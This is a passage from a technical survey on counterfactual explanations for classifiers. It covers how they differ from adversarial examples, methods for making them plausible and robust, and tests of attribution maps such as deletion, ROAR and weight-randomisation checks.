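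Justification is not a test for adversarial examples. The counterfactual at (−0.96, 0.19) is justified, because a straight line connects it to a typical positive case at (1, 0) and the score $x_1+5x_2$ rises along that line. In any linear model, the region assigned to a class has no separate pockets, so one correctly classified example in that region justifies every counterfactual there. Checking for justification can therefore detect isolated pockets but not a tilted boundary. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, and they mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples generally meet their definition.

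In a separate workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues also measure closeness to the data. They divide the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, Growing Spheres returned a counterfactual with a ratio of 0.82 and HCLS one with a ratio of 12.98. With a reasonably large training set, the point at (−0.96, 0.19) would fail this test, because it is nearly 1 away from any correctly classified positive case. But in the example with the misplaced boundary, a point such as (0.05, 0) passes both tests because it lies beside real negative cases and connects to them, even though it is actually positive.

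### What separates an explanation from an attack?

Neither the objective nor these tests can separate the two, so researchers have looked for other differences. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as a counterfactual "by a different name", but thought the two differed in realism as well as in the choice of distance. In their view, adversarial images do not come from the space of real images and so do not describe possible worlds. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift reply that people have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled networks. An input that someone can put in front of a camera is possible, even if it would never arise by chance.

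Other researchers distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by purpose, since an explanation should draw attention to a change and an attack should conceal it. Freiesleben objects that an applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want a realistic input because it is harder to detect. A definition should not depend on the intentions of whoever runs the search.

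Browne and Swift argue that the difference depends on what the changed features mean to people. Income and grades mean something to an applicant but the redness of one pixel does not, so the same calculation explains a loan decision but not an image label. They conclude that counterfactuals for image networks would have to refer to concepts inside the network. For example, an explanation might be that the network would have predicted "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They acknowledge that researchers have found clear meanings for only some units.

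This explains well why some counterfactuals are unintelligible, but not which ones are adversarial. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant declares two extra pets, and her application is adversarial even though everyone understands the feature she changed. He also cites researchers who construct adversarial examples for tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant.

Freiesleben uses a thought experiment to support his criterion that an adversarial example must be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that gives the right answer for every input that has one. We could still search for the image closest to a given three that the model classifies as a nine, and that image really would be a nine. Such a model has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must differ. His definitions also require a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original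 input, while an adversarial example may be anywhere within a chosen distance.

A counterfactual explanation should stay as close as possible to the original input, because any unnecessary change looks like a cause. If a counterfactual changed an applicant's gender along with her income, when changing her income alone would have been enough to change the decision, she would wrongly conclude that gender had played a part.

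Misclassification fits the examples best of these proposals. It counts (−0.96, 0.19) as both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, and (0, 0) in the model with the score $x_1$ as a counterfactual only. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to know the correct answer for an input that the search invented. Freiesleben concedes that attacks on images achieve misclassification more or less by accident and that nobody has formalised it well. Browne and Swift argue that no independent truth exists for loans, bail and hiring, since the decision itself determines what happens. This is probably too strong for loans, because a bank can observe whether its borrowers repay, although it can't observe this for applicants it refuses or for imaginary ones.

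### Patterns that predict the class but that people do not use

Even when a correct answer exists, it may depend on how the input was produced. This matters if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, adversarial examples arise from predictive but non-robust features.

To illustrate, suppose the classes in the two-class example instead have means (−1, −0.02) and (1, 0.02), with the same standard deviations. A classifier using either feature alone is now correct in 97.7% of cases, and the best possible classifier, which uses both, is correct in 99.8%. The best classifier's score is $8x_1+400x_2$, the logarithm of the odds that a case is positive.

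At (−1, −0.02) the score is −16, and the nearest counterfactual is almost exactly (−1, 0.02). The first feature still has a typical negative value, while the second has moved by 0.04 to a typical positive one. If people cannot perceive such a small difference, they will regard the result as an adversarial example. The distance that Wachter and colleagues suggested does not exclude this counterfactual either, since under that distance a change of 0.04 in $x_2$ is as large as a change of 2 in $x_1$.

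Yet the classifier makes no mistake here. Cases near (−1, 0.02) are rare, but half of those that occur naturally are positive. But if someone adds 0.04 to the second feature of a negative case, the case remains negative. The same input can therefore be evidence of a different class or the product of an attack, and no test based only on the input, the model and the data distribution can distinguish the two.

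Freiesleben suggests defining adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that alter the prediction. This definition would determine whether the example is adversarial, but applying it requires at least partial knowledge of the causal structure, and he doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

A method that discarded every counterfactual of this kind would hide something true about the model. The second feature supplies half of the 16 units of evidence at (−1, −0.02), and an engineer who never saw a counterfactual that changed it would not know that the classifier relies on it. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement about what the model believes, which "need not reflect reality". By that definition, even the point at (−0.96, 0.19) explains the model correctly, although the model is poor.

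Whether to show such a counterfactual depends on which of Wachter's three purposes it has to serve. Learning that two more pets would have changed the decision does not help an applicant who wants to qualify for a loan next year. But it may be the most useful thing the bank could tell her if she wants to contest the refusal, because it shows that the decision depended on how many pets she has.

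## Can a counterfactual be close to the data, non-adversarial and true to the model?

A bank that wants to give an applicant sound advice needs a counterfactual that meets several conditions at once. Let $x$ be her application, $x'$ the counterfactual, $h(x')$ the class the model predicts for it, and $c$ the class she wants. Let $p(x'\mid c)$ be the density of real cases of class $c$ at $x'$, and let $y(x')$ be the correct class. The four conditions are:

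1. Validity: the model gives the target class, $h(x') = c$.
2. Plausibility: the density under that class exceeds a threshold, $p(x'\mid c)\ge\tau$.
3. Robustness: the prediction holds throughout a small ball, so $h(x'+\delta)=c$ whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert\le r$.
4. Real change: the correct class changes too, $y(x')=c$.

A counterfactual that is valid without a real change of class is adversarial in Freiesleben's sense.

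Running the model once is enough to check validity. Checking robustness also requires only the model, but sampling points in the ball can't prove that there are no failures, even if it finds none. For a linear score $f$ with weights $w$, the largest safe radius is $f(x')/\lVert w\rVert$. Estimating the density requires labelled examples of class $c$, but not a label for $x'$. A label for $x'$ is needed only to check whether the change is real, and $x'$ may not exist outside the search.

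The nearest substitute is the probability that a naturally occurring case at $x'$ belongs to class $c$:

$$P(c\mid x')=\frac{\pi_c\,p(x'\mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(x'\mid k)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the population. This requires the densities of all the classes, and plausibility alone does not make it high. To see this, take the two-class data from the previous section, centred on (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a model with the score $x_1+5x_2+0.5$, which accepts cases too readily. The original input is (−1, 0).

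| Counterfactual | Score | Safe radius | Density, as a share of the class's peak | Probability that the case is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.98, 0.10) | 0.02 | 0.004 | almost 0 | 0.04% |
| (−0.3, 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.4% | 8% |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 13.5% | 50% |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 61% | 98% |

The top row is roughly what an unconstrained search would return. A density threshold of 3% of the peak excludes it but keeps about 97% of real positive cases. However, (−0.3, 0) also passes the threshold and is robust to changes of up to 0.04, even though 92% of cases like it are negative. If negative cases were 20 times as common as positive ones, the probability in the last row would fall from 98% to 73%, while the density would stay the same. Checking the first three conditions therefore makes an adversarial result less likely but cannot rule it out.

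### Density, outlier scores and uncertainty

The most direct method adds the density condition to the search. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, adopt this formulation from Artelt and Hammer:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')=c,\quad p(x'\mid c)\ge\tau.$$

Since nobody knows the true density, every method needs a stand-in for it. Some researchers fit a density estimator to the data and confine the search to dense regions. Others use an outlier score, such as the distance from $x'$ to the nearest real case of the target class. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues average the distance over many cases of that class, so that one unusual case can't make a counterfactual look plausible (*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, 2023).

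This average can be misleading when a class is not a compact cluster. Suppose the target class forms a ring of radius 1. A point on the ring is on average 1.27 away from the other members, while the empty centre is 1 away from all of them. The centre would then score as more plausible than any real case.

The model's own uncertainty can also stand in for closeness to the data. Schut and colleagues look for inputs that the model assigns to the target class with high confidence, so they need no separate model of the data. This works only if the model is less confident away from the data, but Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can be extremely confident there. When Altmeyer and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary digit classifier, it turned a nine into a "seven" that looked like an adversarial example.

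Conformal prediction gives a more careful measure of uncertainty. An engineer sets aside some labelled cases, scores how badly the correct label fits each one according to the model, and picks a cutoff so that, say, 95% of the scores are at or below it. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is at or below the cutoff, so a clear case gets one label and an ambiguous one gets several. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to keep counterfactuals out of regions where the model is uncertain, with formal guarantees. The standard conformal guarantee applies to new cases drawn from the same distribution as those set aside, so it does not automatically extend to a counterfactual, which is found by a search.

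### Letting a generative model propose the change

Instead of penalising unrealistic inputs, a method can search the codes of a generative model, as C-CHVAE does. REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, is a similar method. With $z$ as a code of a variational autoencoder and $G$ as its decoder, it solves

$$\min_z\ \text{loss}\big(f(G(z)),\,c\big)+\lambda\,d\big(x,G(z)\big).$$

REVISE decodes every candidate with an autoencoder, so each one looks about as realistic as the autoencoder allows. It produced a far more convincing digit than Schut's method or Wachter's when changing a nine into a seven, and the classifier was highly confident about all three results.

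Autoencoders tend to produce blurred images, and more recent methods use diffusion models. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe the usual procedure. One adds noise to the original image until some of its detail is gone, then lets the diffusion model remove the noise step by step while a classifier steers it towards the target class. Bayes' rule gives the direction of each step:

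$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla\log p(x)+\nabla\log p(c\mid x).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which makes the image more realistic, and the classifier supplies the second.

Ordinary classifiers give poor gradients on noisy images, so a method called DiME estimates a clean image at every step and computes the classifier's gradient there, which takes around 1,800 steps for one counterfactual. Another method, DVCE, adds a second classifier that is adversarially robust. Where the two classifiers' gradients disagree, DVCE projects the robust one's gradient onto a cone around the gradient of the classifier being explained and uses the result. The resulting image therefore depends partly on a network other than the one being explained. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* calls such an added classifier a confounding element and proposes a "consensus guidance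 mechanism" to reduce its influence.

Oueslati and colleagues avoid the external classifier by building one into the diffusion model. This classifier first predicts concepts that people understand, which a user can switch on or off. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they report that the method changed the prediction at least as often as the methods they compared it with, and that its images stayed closer to the originals. But the counterfactuals explain the built-in classifier, so the method doesn't help someone who wants to understand a separate model already in use.

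CounterFlow uses flow matching, which learns a velocity for every point on a path from one image to another. During training, it takes images from two classes and pairs each source image $x_0$ with the most similar target image $x_1$ in a small batch. It moves along the straight line between them, $x_s=(1-s)x_0+s\,x_1$, and trains a network $v$ to minimise

$$\lVert v(x_s,s)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2+\lambda\,s\,\text{loss}\big(f(x_s+\epsilon\,v(x_s,s)),\,c\big).$$

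The network $v$ also receives the source and target classes as inputs. The first term trains it to move towards a real image of the target class. The second term rewards steps that the explained classifier assigns to that class, and has more weight near the end of the path. To explain a new image, the method starts from that image and follows the learned velocity, using 40 steps in the experiments.

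On CIFAR10, the classifier assigned all of CounterFlow's images to the target class. Their Fréchet Inception Distance from real images of that class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for an older method, C3LT. This measure compares two sets of images using a neural network's features, and lower values mean greater similarity. A fast version of DiME changed the prediction in only 16% of cases and needed about 900 times as much computation. CounterFlow also scored best for realism on handwritten digits, but the features used for that score came from the classifier being explained, so an image that fools the classifier might also score as realistic.

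### Robust to which change?

The third condition concerns changes to the counterfactual itself. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) uses "robust" in the other sense, for a counterfactual that stays valid when every weight and bias of the model changes by at most $\Delta$. It places work by Maragno and colleagues (2023) in a different group of methods, which protect against noise in how people carry out the advice.

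A linear model shows how these requirements differ. If each weight and the constant term may change by $\Delta$, the lowest possible score is

$$f(x')-\Delta\big(\lVert x'\rVert_1+1\big),$$

where $\lVert x'\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. If the input may instead move by a distance $r$, the lowest score is $f(x')-r\lVert w\rVert$. For the model in the table, take the counterfactual (0, 0) and set both limits to 0.1. Changes to the model can lower the score from 0.5 to 0.4 at worst, because the weights multiply features that are 0. Changes to the input can lower it to −0.01, which reverses the decision. A guarantee of one kind therefore says little about the other.

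Jiang and colleagues look for the closest $x'$ that lies in a plausible region and keeps a non-negative score under every permitted change to the model. There are infinitely many such changes, so their algorithm alternates between two problems. It finds the closest plausible counterfactual with a non-negative score under every model on a short list, then finds the permitted model that gives this counterfactual the lowest score and adds it to the list. It stops when no permitted model gives the counterfactual a negative score. For ReLU networks, both problems become mixed-integer linear programs, which standard software can solve exactly. They prove that the procedure converges and, under stated conditions, that it finds a solution with the robustness guarantee. On four datasets, they report better robustness and plausibility than six other methods, five of which also aim at robustness.

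Their plausible region is the convex hull of the original input and several nearby training examples, which is the set of all weighted averages of these points. Each training example must receive the target class under every permitted change to the model. The search can stay close to the original within this region, but an average of real cases, such as two images of digits, may not be realistic. The training examples also need not belong to the target class, so examples that the model confidently misclassifies can help define what counts as plausible.

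### Realism that the model never learned

A counterfactual can meet all four conditions without being informative about the model. Suppose a generator ignores the classifier and, given an image of a three and the target "five", draws a convincing five in the same handwriting. The drawing is realistic and really is a five. Any good classifier would accept it, and small changes to it would not alter the prediction, so it meets all four conditions. But the generator would produce the same drawing whichever good classifier we were trying to explain.

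CounterFlow comes fairly close to this extreme. Sevellec and colleagues removed the term that rewards the classifier's target class, so the classifier influenced training only by sorting the images into classes. The generator still changed the prediction for 68.9% of CIFAR10 images. With the full method, the prediction usually changed early along the path, and the remaining steps mostly made the image more realistic. A user who compares only the first and last images can't tell which differences changed the prediction.

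The researchers also trained the generator to explain two other classifiers. One was the original network without the normalisation step that rescales its inputs, and removing that step made it less accurate. The other was an adversarially robust network.

| Classifier explained | Accuracy | Valid counterfactuals | Distance from real images of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 100% | 62.5 |
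| Original without input normalisation | 86.3% | 100% | 64.0 |
| Adversarially robust | 87.5% | 83.5% | 55.7 |

Sevellec and colleagues see the second row as a strength, because it shows that the method does not need an accurate classifier. But it also means that a user could not tell which classifier is worse by how realistic the counterfactuals look. The evidence is limited because the two classifiers share all their weights. The distance also describes whole sets of images, so individual counterfactuals may have differed more. The robust classifier was harder to explain, and its counterfactuals were the most realistic. The researchers suggest that small, meaningless changes no longer changed its prediction, so only images whose content had really changed crossed the decision boundary.

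Every valid counterfactual still explains the model correctly by Wachter's definition. But it can mislead people, because they usually take it to mean that no smaller change would have been enough. In the two-class example, a reader given the counterfactual (0.5, 0) might conclude that $x_1$ has to rise by 1.5, but the model would already have changed its decision at (−0.98, 0.10). A bank can avoid this misunderstanding by saying that it searched only among realistic applications.

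### Limiting realism to what the model supports

Altmeyer and colleagues want the counterfactual itself to show whether the model has learned realistic classes. They judge a counterfactual's plausibility against the true distribution of the target class, $p(x\mid c)$. They call it faithful if it could be a draw from $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, the distribution that the model, with parameters $\theta$, has learned for that class.

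An ordinary classifier does not come with such a distribution, so they construct one from its scores. They treat the negative score, $-f_c(x)$, as an energy and give inputs with low energy a high probability:

$$p_\theta(x\mid c)\propto e^{f_c(x)}.$$

To draw samples from it, they start from random inputs and repeatedly take a small step that raises the score, plus a little noise $r_j$:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla f_c(x_j)+\epsilon\,r_j.$$

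The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these samples.

Their search method, ECCCo, minimises

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x'),c\big)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')-\lambda_2\,f_c(x')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first two terms come from Wachter's method. The third pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical of the class according to the model, and $\Omega$ penalises inputs to which conformal prediction would assign several labels. No generator is used, so any realism in the counterfactual has to come from the classifier. A variant, ECCCo+, searches along the main directions of variation in the data, which adds a little information from outside the classifier.

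The table shows results for California Housing, a dataset of house prices, with two ensembles (groups of networks whose outputs are averaged). One ensemble contained ordinary classifiers and the other contained joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Each cell gives unfaithfulness, then implausibility, and lower is better for both.

| Method | Ordinary classifiers | Joint energy models |
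|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 |
| Wachter's | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 |

REVISE produced equally plausible counterfactuals for both ensembles, because their realism came from the autoencoder. With ECCCo, implausibility fell from 1.94 to 0.69 when the model itself had learned what the data look like, so its counterfactuals helped to distinguish the two models, as Altmeyer and colleagues intended. For the joint energy models, ECCCo+ and REVISE were both close to the best on plausibility and faithfulness, so the two need not conflict when the model has learned the data well.

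The results for faithfulness are less impressive. ECCCo minimises the same energy that determines the samples in the test, which gives it an advantage over REVISE. Even so, its unfaithfulness for the ordinary classifiers was only 9% below that of Wachter's method. On handwritten digits with a simple network, all the methods scored between 0.243 and 0.248, and ECCCo's images were less plausible than Wachter's. The researchers conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations of the data. The experiments can't establish this, because they include no independent measure of what each model had learned.

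The definition also allows two classifiers that behave identically to have different "faithful" counterfactuals. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves them unchanged. But it also multiplies $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ by $e^{g(x)}$, up to normalisation, which can give the distribution almost any shape. Joint energy training fits $g$ to the data, whereas ordinary training leaves it largely unconstrained. For some models, such as linear ones with unbounded inputs, the distribution doesn't exist, because the score rises without limit in one direction and samples would drift that way forever. Altmeyer and colleagues did find that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless it is regularised.

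### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

If realism should come from the model, engineers can train the model to have it. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals throughout training and use them to correct the network. In each round, they pick some training examples, choose a random target class for each, and run a gradient-based search. They keep two inputs from each search. One is the finished counterfactual $x'$, which has reached a set probability for the target class. The other is an earlier point $\tilde x$, from when no feature had yet changed by more than a small limit, and it serves as an adversarial example with the original label. If $x^+$ is a real example of the target class, the training objective is

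$$\text{loss}(x,y)+\lambda_1\big[f_c(x')-f_c(x^+)\big]+\lambda_2\,\text{loss}(\tilde x,y)+\lambda_3\big[f_c(x^+)^2+f_c(x')^2\big].$$

The second term lowers the target score of the counterfactual and raises that of the real example. If the counterfactual differs systematically from real cases, the network learns to treat this difference as evidence against the class, so the next search can't rely on it. Once counterfactuals resemble real cases, the two parts of the term balance out. The third term trains the network adversarially on examples the search has already produced, and the last term keeps the scores from growing too large.

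The method can also make a network rely less on features that people can't change, such as age. In a linear model with weight $\theta_d$ on feature $d$, the derivative of the second term's bracket with respect to $\theta_d$ is $x'_d-x^+_d$. The researchers set $x^+_d$ equal to $x'_d$ for a protected feature, so the term doesn't affect that feature's weight and strengthens only the other weights. They prove that this makes the classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature if the classes are normally distributed with the same variances and no correlations, and if some changeable feature also helps to tell the classes apart.

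The experiments tested the method with small networks on four artificial datasets, four tabular ones and handwritten digits, and generated the counterfactuals with ECCCo's energy term. The table compares the method with ordinary training on the real data. Average distance is the implausibility score from earlier, and the distribution measure compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole target class. Cost is the distance from the original input to the counterfactual when age, or the top and bottom rows of pixels, must stay fixed. Validity is for searches without that restriction.

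| Data | Change in average distance | Change in distribution measure | Change in cost | Validity, ordinary → counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | −0.2% (not significant) | −34% | −4% (not significant) | 99% → 68% |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
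| Digits | −6% | +70% (not significant) | +35% | 100% → 100% |

Altmeyer and colleagues also report that implausibility fell by up to 90%. That figure comes from an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, where the distribution measure rounds to 0.00 with either kind of training. The average distance fell by 59% on the same data, but this measure is unreliable there because a counterfactual in the empty middle of a ring can score well. The reductions of about 10% in average distance on three of the tabular datasets are probably more typical of what to expect.

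The drop in validity affects these comparisons too. The figures for plausibility and distance from the original input include only successful searches, and for credit card default 28% of searches failed after counterfactual training. The failures may be the harder cases, which would make the remaining counterfactuals look better. The researchers answer that longer searches would succeed more often, and that removing unrealistic solutions close to the original input should make the search harder. The distances also depended on restricting which features could change. When every feature could change, counterfactuals were further from the original input after counterfactual training than after ordinary training, by 33% for California Housing and 41% for the digits.

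Networks trained this way resisted adversarial attacks much better. They usually lost little ordinary accuracy, although the loss was substantial on Give Me Some Credit. Protecting age removed the network's measured sensitivity to age in the credit card data but increased that sensitivity in Give Me Some Credit. The researchers warn that other features may act as proxies for a protected one.

When the researchers trained the network on counterfactuals from REVISE, which uses a generator, the gains were smaller and plausibility sometimes got worse. They argue that the generator, an autoencoder, had already made the counterfactuals realistic, so the network had little to learn from them.

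Like the maps of any retrained network, these counterfactuals explain only the new model. A bank might use counterfactual training to prepare its next model. In experiments, the method still worked when applied only in the second half of training.

### Is adversarial training enough?

Adversarial training is simpler and gives networks clearer gradients, so it might also give them more plausible counterfactuals. Senthilkumar's bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), tested this with one small network design for handwritten digits and another for California Housing. He trained each in the ordinary way and against attacks of three strengths, then generated counterfactuals with ECCCo's energy term. One set of searches stopped once the target class reached a probability of 50%. In the other set, each search ran until the score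 had almost stopped changing or it reached 1,000 steps. The table gives the implausibility of the counterfactuals. The numbers can't be compared across the two datasets because they use different distance measures.

| Training | Digits, stopped at 50% | Digits, continued | Housing, stopped at 50% | Housing, continued | Housing, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.437 | 0.390 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 85.7% |
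| Weak attack | 0.416 | 0.262 | 1.39 | 2.63 | 84.0% |
| Medium attack | 0.411 | 0.236 | 1.22 | 2.88 | 81.0% |
| Strong attack | 0.412 | 0.221 | 1.20 | 2.76 | 77.1% |

For digits, adversarial training made the counterfactuals more plausible under both stopping rules, with a much larger gain when the search continued past the decision boundary. For housing, it made counterfactuals near the boundary more plausible but those from continued searches less so, and the model's accuracy fell by up to 8.6 percentage points. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs that are most typical under the model away from the real data. He adds that a small change to tabular features can alter what a case means, while a small change to an image rarely does. If so, some of the adversarial examples used in training may have had the wrong label.

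The energy term may explain part of the housing result. Continuing the search on the housing data raised implausibility from 1.67 to 2.36 even for the ordinary network, while continuing it on the digits lowered implausibility. A search that keeps following a rising score can move away from the data, as it would in a linear model.

The counterfactual training experiments appear more favourable to tabular data. When Altmeyer and colleagues kept only the adversarial term, plausibility still improved considerably on the real tabular datasets, and on two of them the full objective did no better than one of its parts alone. But their searches stopped once the target class reached a set probability, a rule closer to the one under which Senthilkumar also found an improvement. A bank that relies on adversarial training should therefore check plausibility where its own search stops.

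## How can an attribution map be tested when the model's reasons are unknown?

Researchers can't check an attribution map directly, because they don't know which features the network relied on. A counterfactual is easier to check, since running the model once shows whether it changes the prediction. Researchers test attribution maps indirectly by deleting pixels, scrambling the network's weights, or building images in which they know where the evidence lies. The results often conflict. According to Sarpong and Commey, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

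### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

A deletion test replaces pixels with black, an average colour or a blurred copy, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the class score falls. If these pixels matter to the class score, it should fall quickly. The test takes little compute, since it only requires running the network on the altered images.

Deletion tests produce images that look like nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Bhalla and colleagues describe a classifier that tells cows from camels. Painting a uniform colour over the sky in a photograph of a camel may drastically change the prediction, even though the sky was irrelevant to it. SHAP and LIME have the same problem with unnatural inputs.

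In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

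### Removing pixels and retraining

This result led Hooker and colleagues to a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which has three steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The shares run from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

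Lower accuracy in the new networks means that the removed pixels contained more useful information. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking of the pixels and with a Sobel filter, a simple formula that marks edges. Neither control uses the network, so a map that describes the network should beat both.

They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each altered dataset. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than the edge filter. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad did not help, and for the gradient and integrated gradients it was worse than using a single map.

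Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives over the noisy copies, and VarGrad takes their variance. If $g$ is the derivative for one pixel at a random noisy copy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \mathrm{Var}(g) + (\mathbb{E}[g])^2.$$

Hooker and colleagues observed that the average gradient is often small, which makes the two methods' maps nearly the same. A pixel then ranks highly when its derivative fluctuates strongly among inputs close to the image, even if the fluctuations cancel out. Such a map may locate the object well without showing how any pixel affects the model's score. The researchers noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, but they did not settle why the results differed.

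Later work suggests that ROAR results depend partly on how scattered the removed pixels are. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing a compact patch destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR10. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, the retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but matched it once the researchers smoothed its maps.

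Smoothing a map uses no information about the network, so this gain is poor evidence that the map became more faithful. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related benchmark. The case for separating the effects of missing information from those of unfamiliar images has held up, and so has the use of controls that ignore the network, but ROAR's ranking of methods is much less reliable.

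### Does retraining test the wrong model?

ROAR evaluates retrained networks, while the maps explain the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats a ROAR result as evidence about which features matter in the dataset, more than in one particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

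That is reasonable when accuracy drops, but the result is hard to interpret when it doesn't. Suppose two features are always equal and a model uses only $x_1$. A correct map ranks $x_1$ first. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model learns from $x_2$ and loses no accuracy. The same happens if a map wrongly ranks $x_2$ first and we remove $x_2$ instead. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of removal, because accuracy falls sharply once the last redundant feature is removed. This can reveal that features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

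Their own artificial example shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. It has 16 features, and the class depends on the sign of a hidden number. Four features contain a weak trace of this number, and all 16 share a noise term roughly ten times as strong. The researchers fitted a linear model and then used the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly in the ordinary deletion test, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until those 12 features were gone.

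Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model trained on all 16 features uses the 12 uninformative ones, because they help it estimate and subtract the shared noise. The deletion test was therefore arguably right about which features the model uses, while ROAR was right about which features are informative in the data.

Retraining can also make a good map look useless. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a white six on a black background, painting them grey leaves a grey six, which a new network can easily learn to recognize.

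Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. For each image they keep either the $k$ highest-scoring or the $k$ lowest-scoring pixels, set the rest to zero, and train separate networks on the two sets of images:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the pixels the map ranks lowest are more useful than those it ranks highest. Shah and colleagues applied this test to four image datasets. The gradients of ordinary networks sometimes passed, as with a small network that read house numbers, but could also fail badly. The gradients of adversarially trained networks passed fairly consistently, which agrees with the clearer gradient maps these networks produce. However, the test still measures what is useful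 to a new network.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a more modest requirement, that a map should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested smaller networks.

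The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Neither did the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Both kinds of map that hardly changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no network or training data.

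With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after scrambling fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Both methods multiply by the input, which explains much of the remaining similarity. For example, a white digit on a black background stays recognisable whatever random numbers we multiply its pixels by.

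Edges can also appear without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The derivative for pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU unit is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the nearby units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, some are active and some are not, so the score differs from its surroundings. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones.

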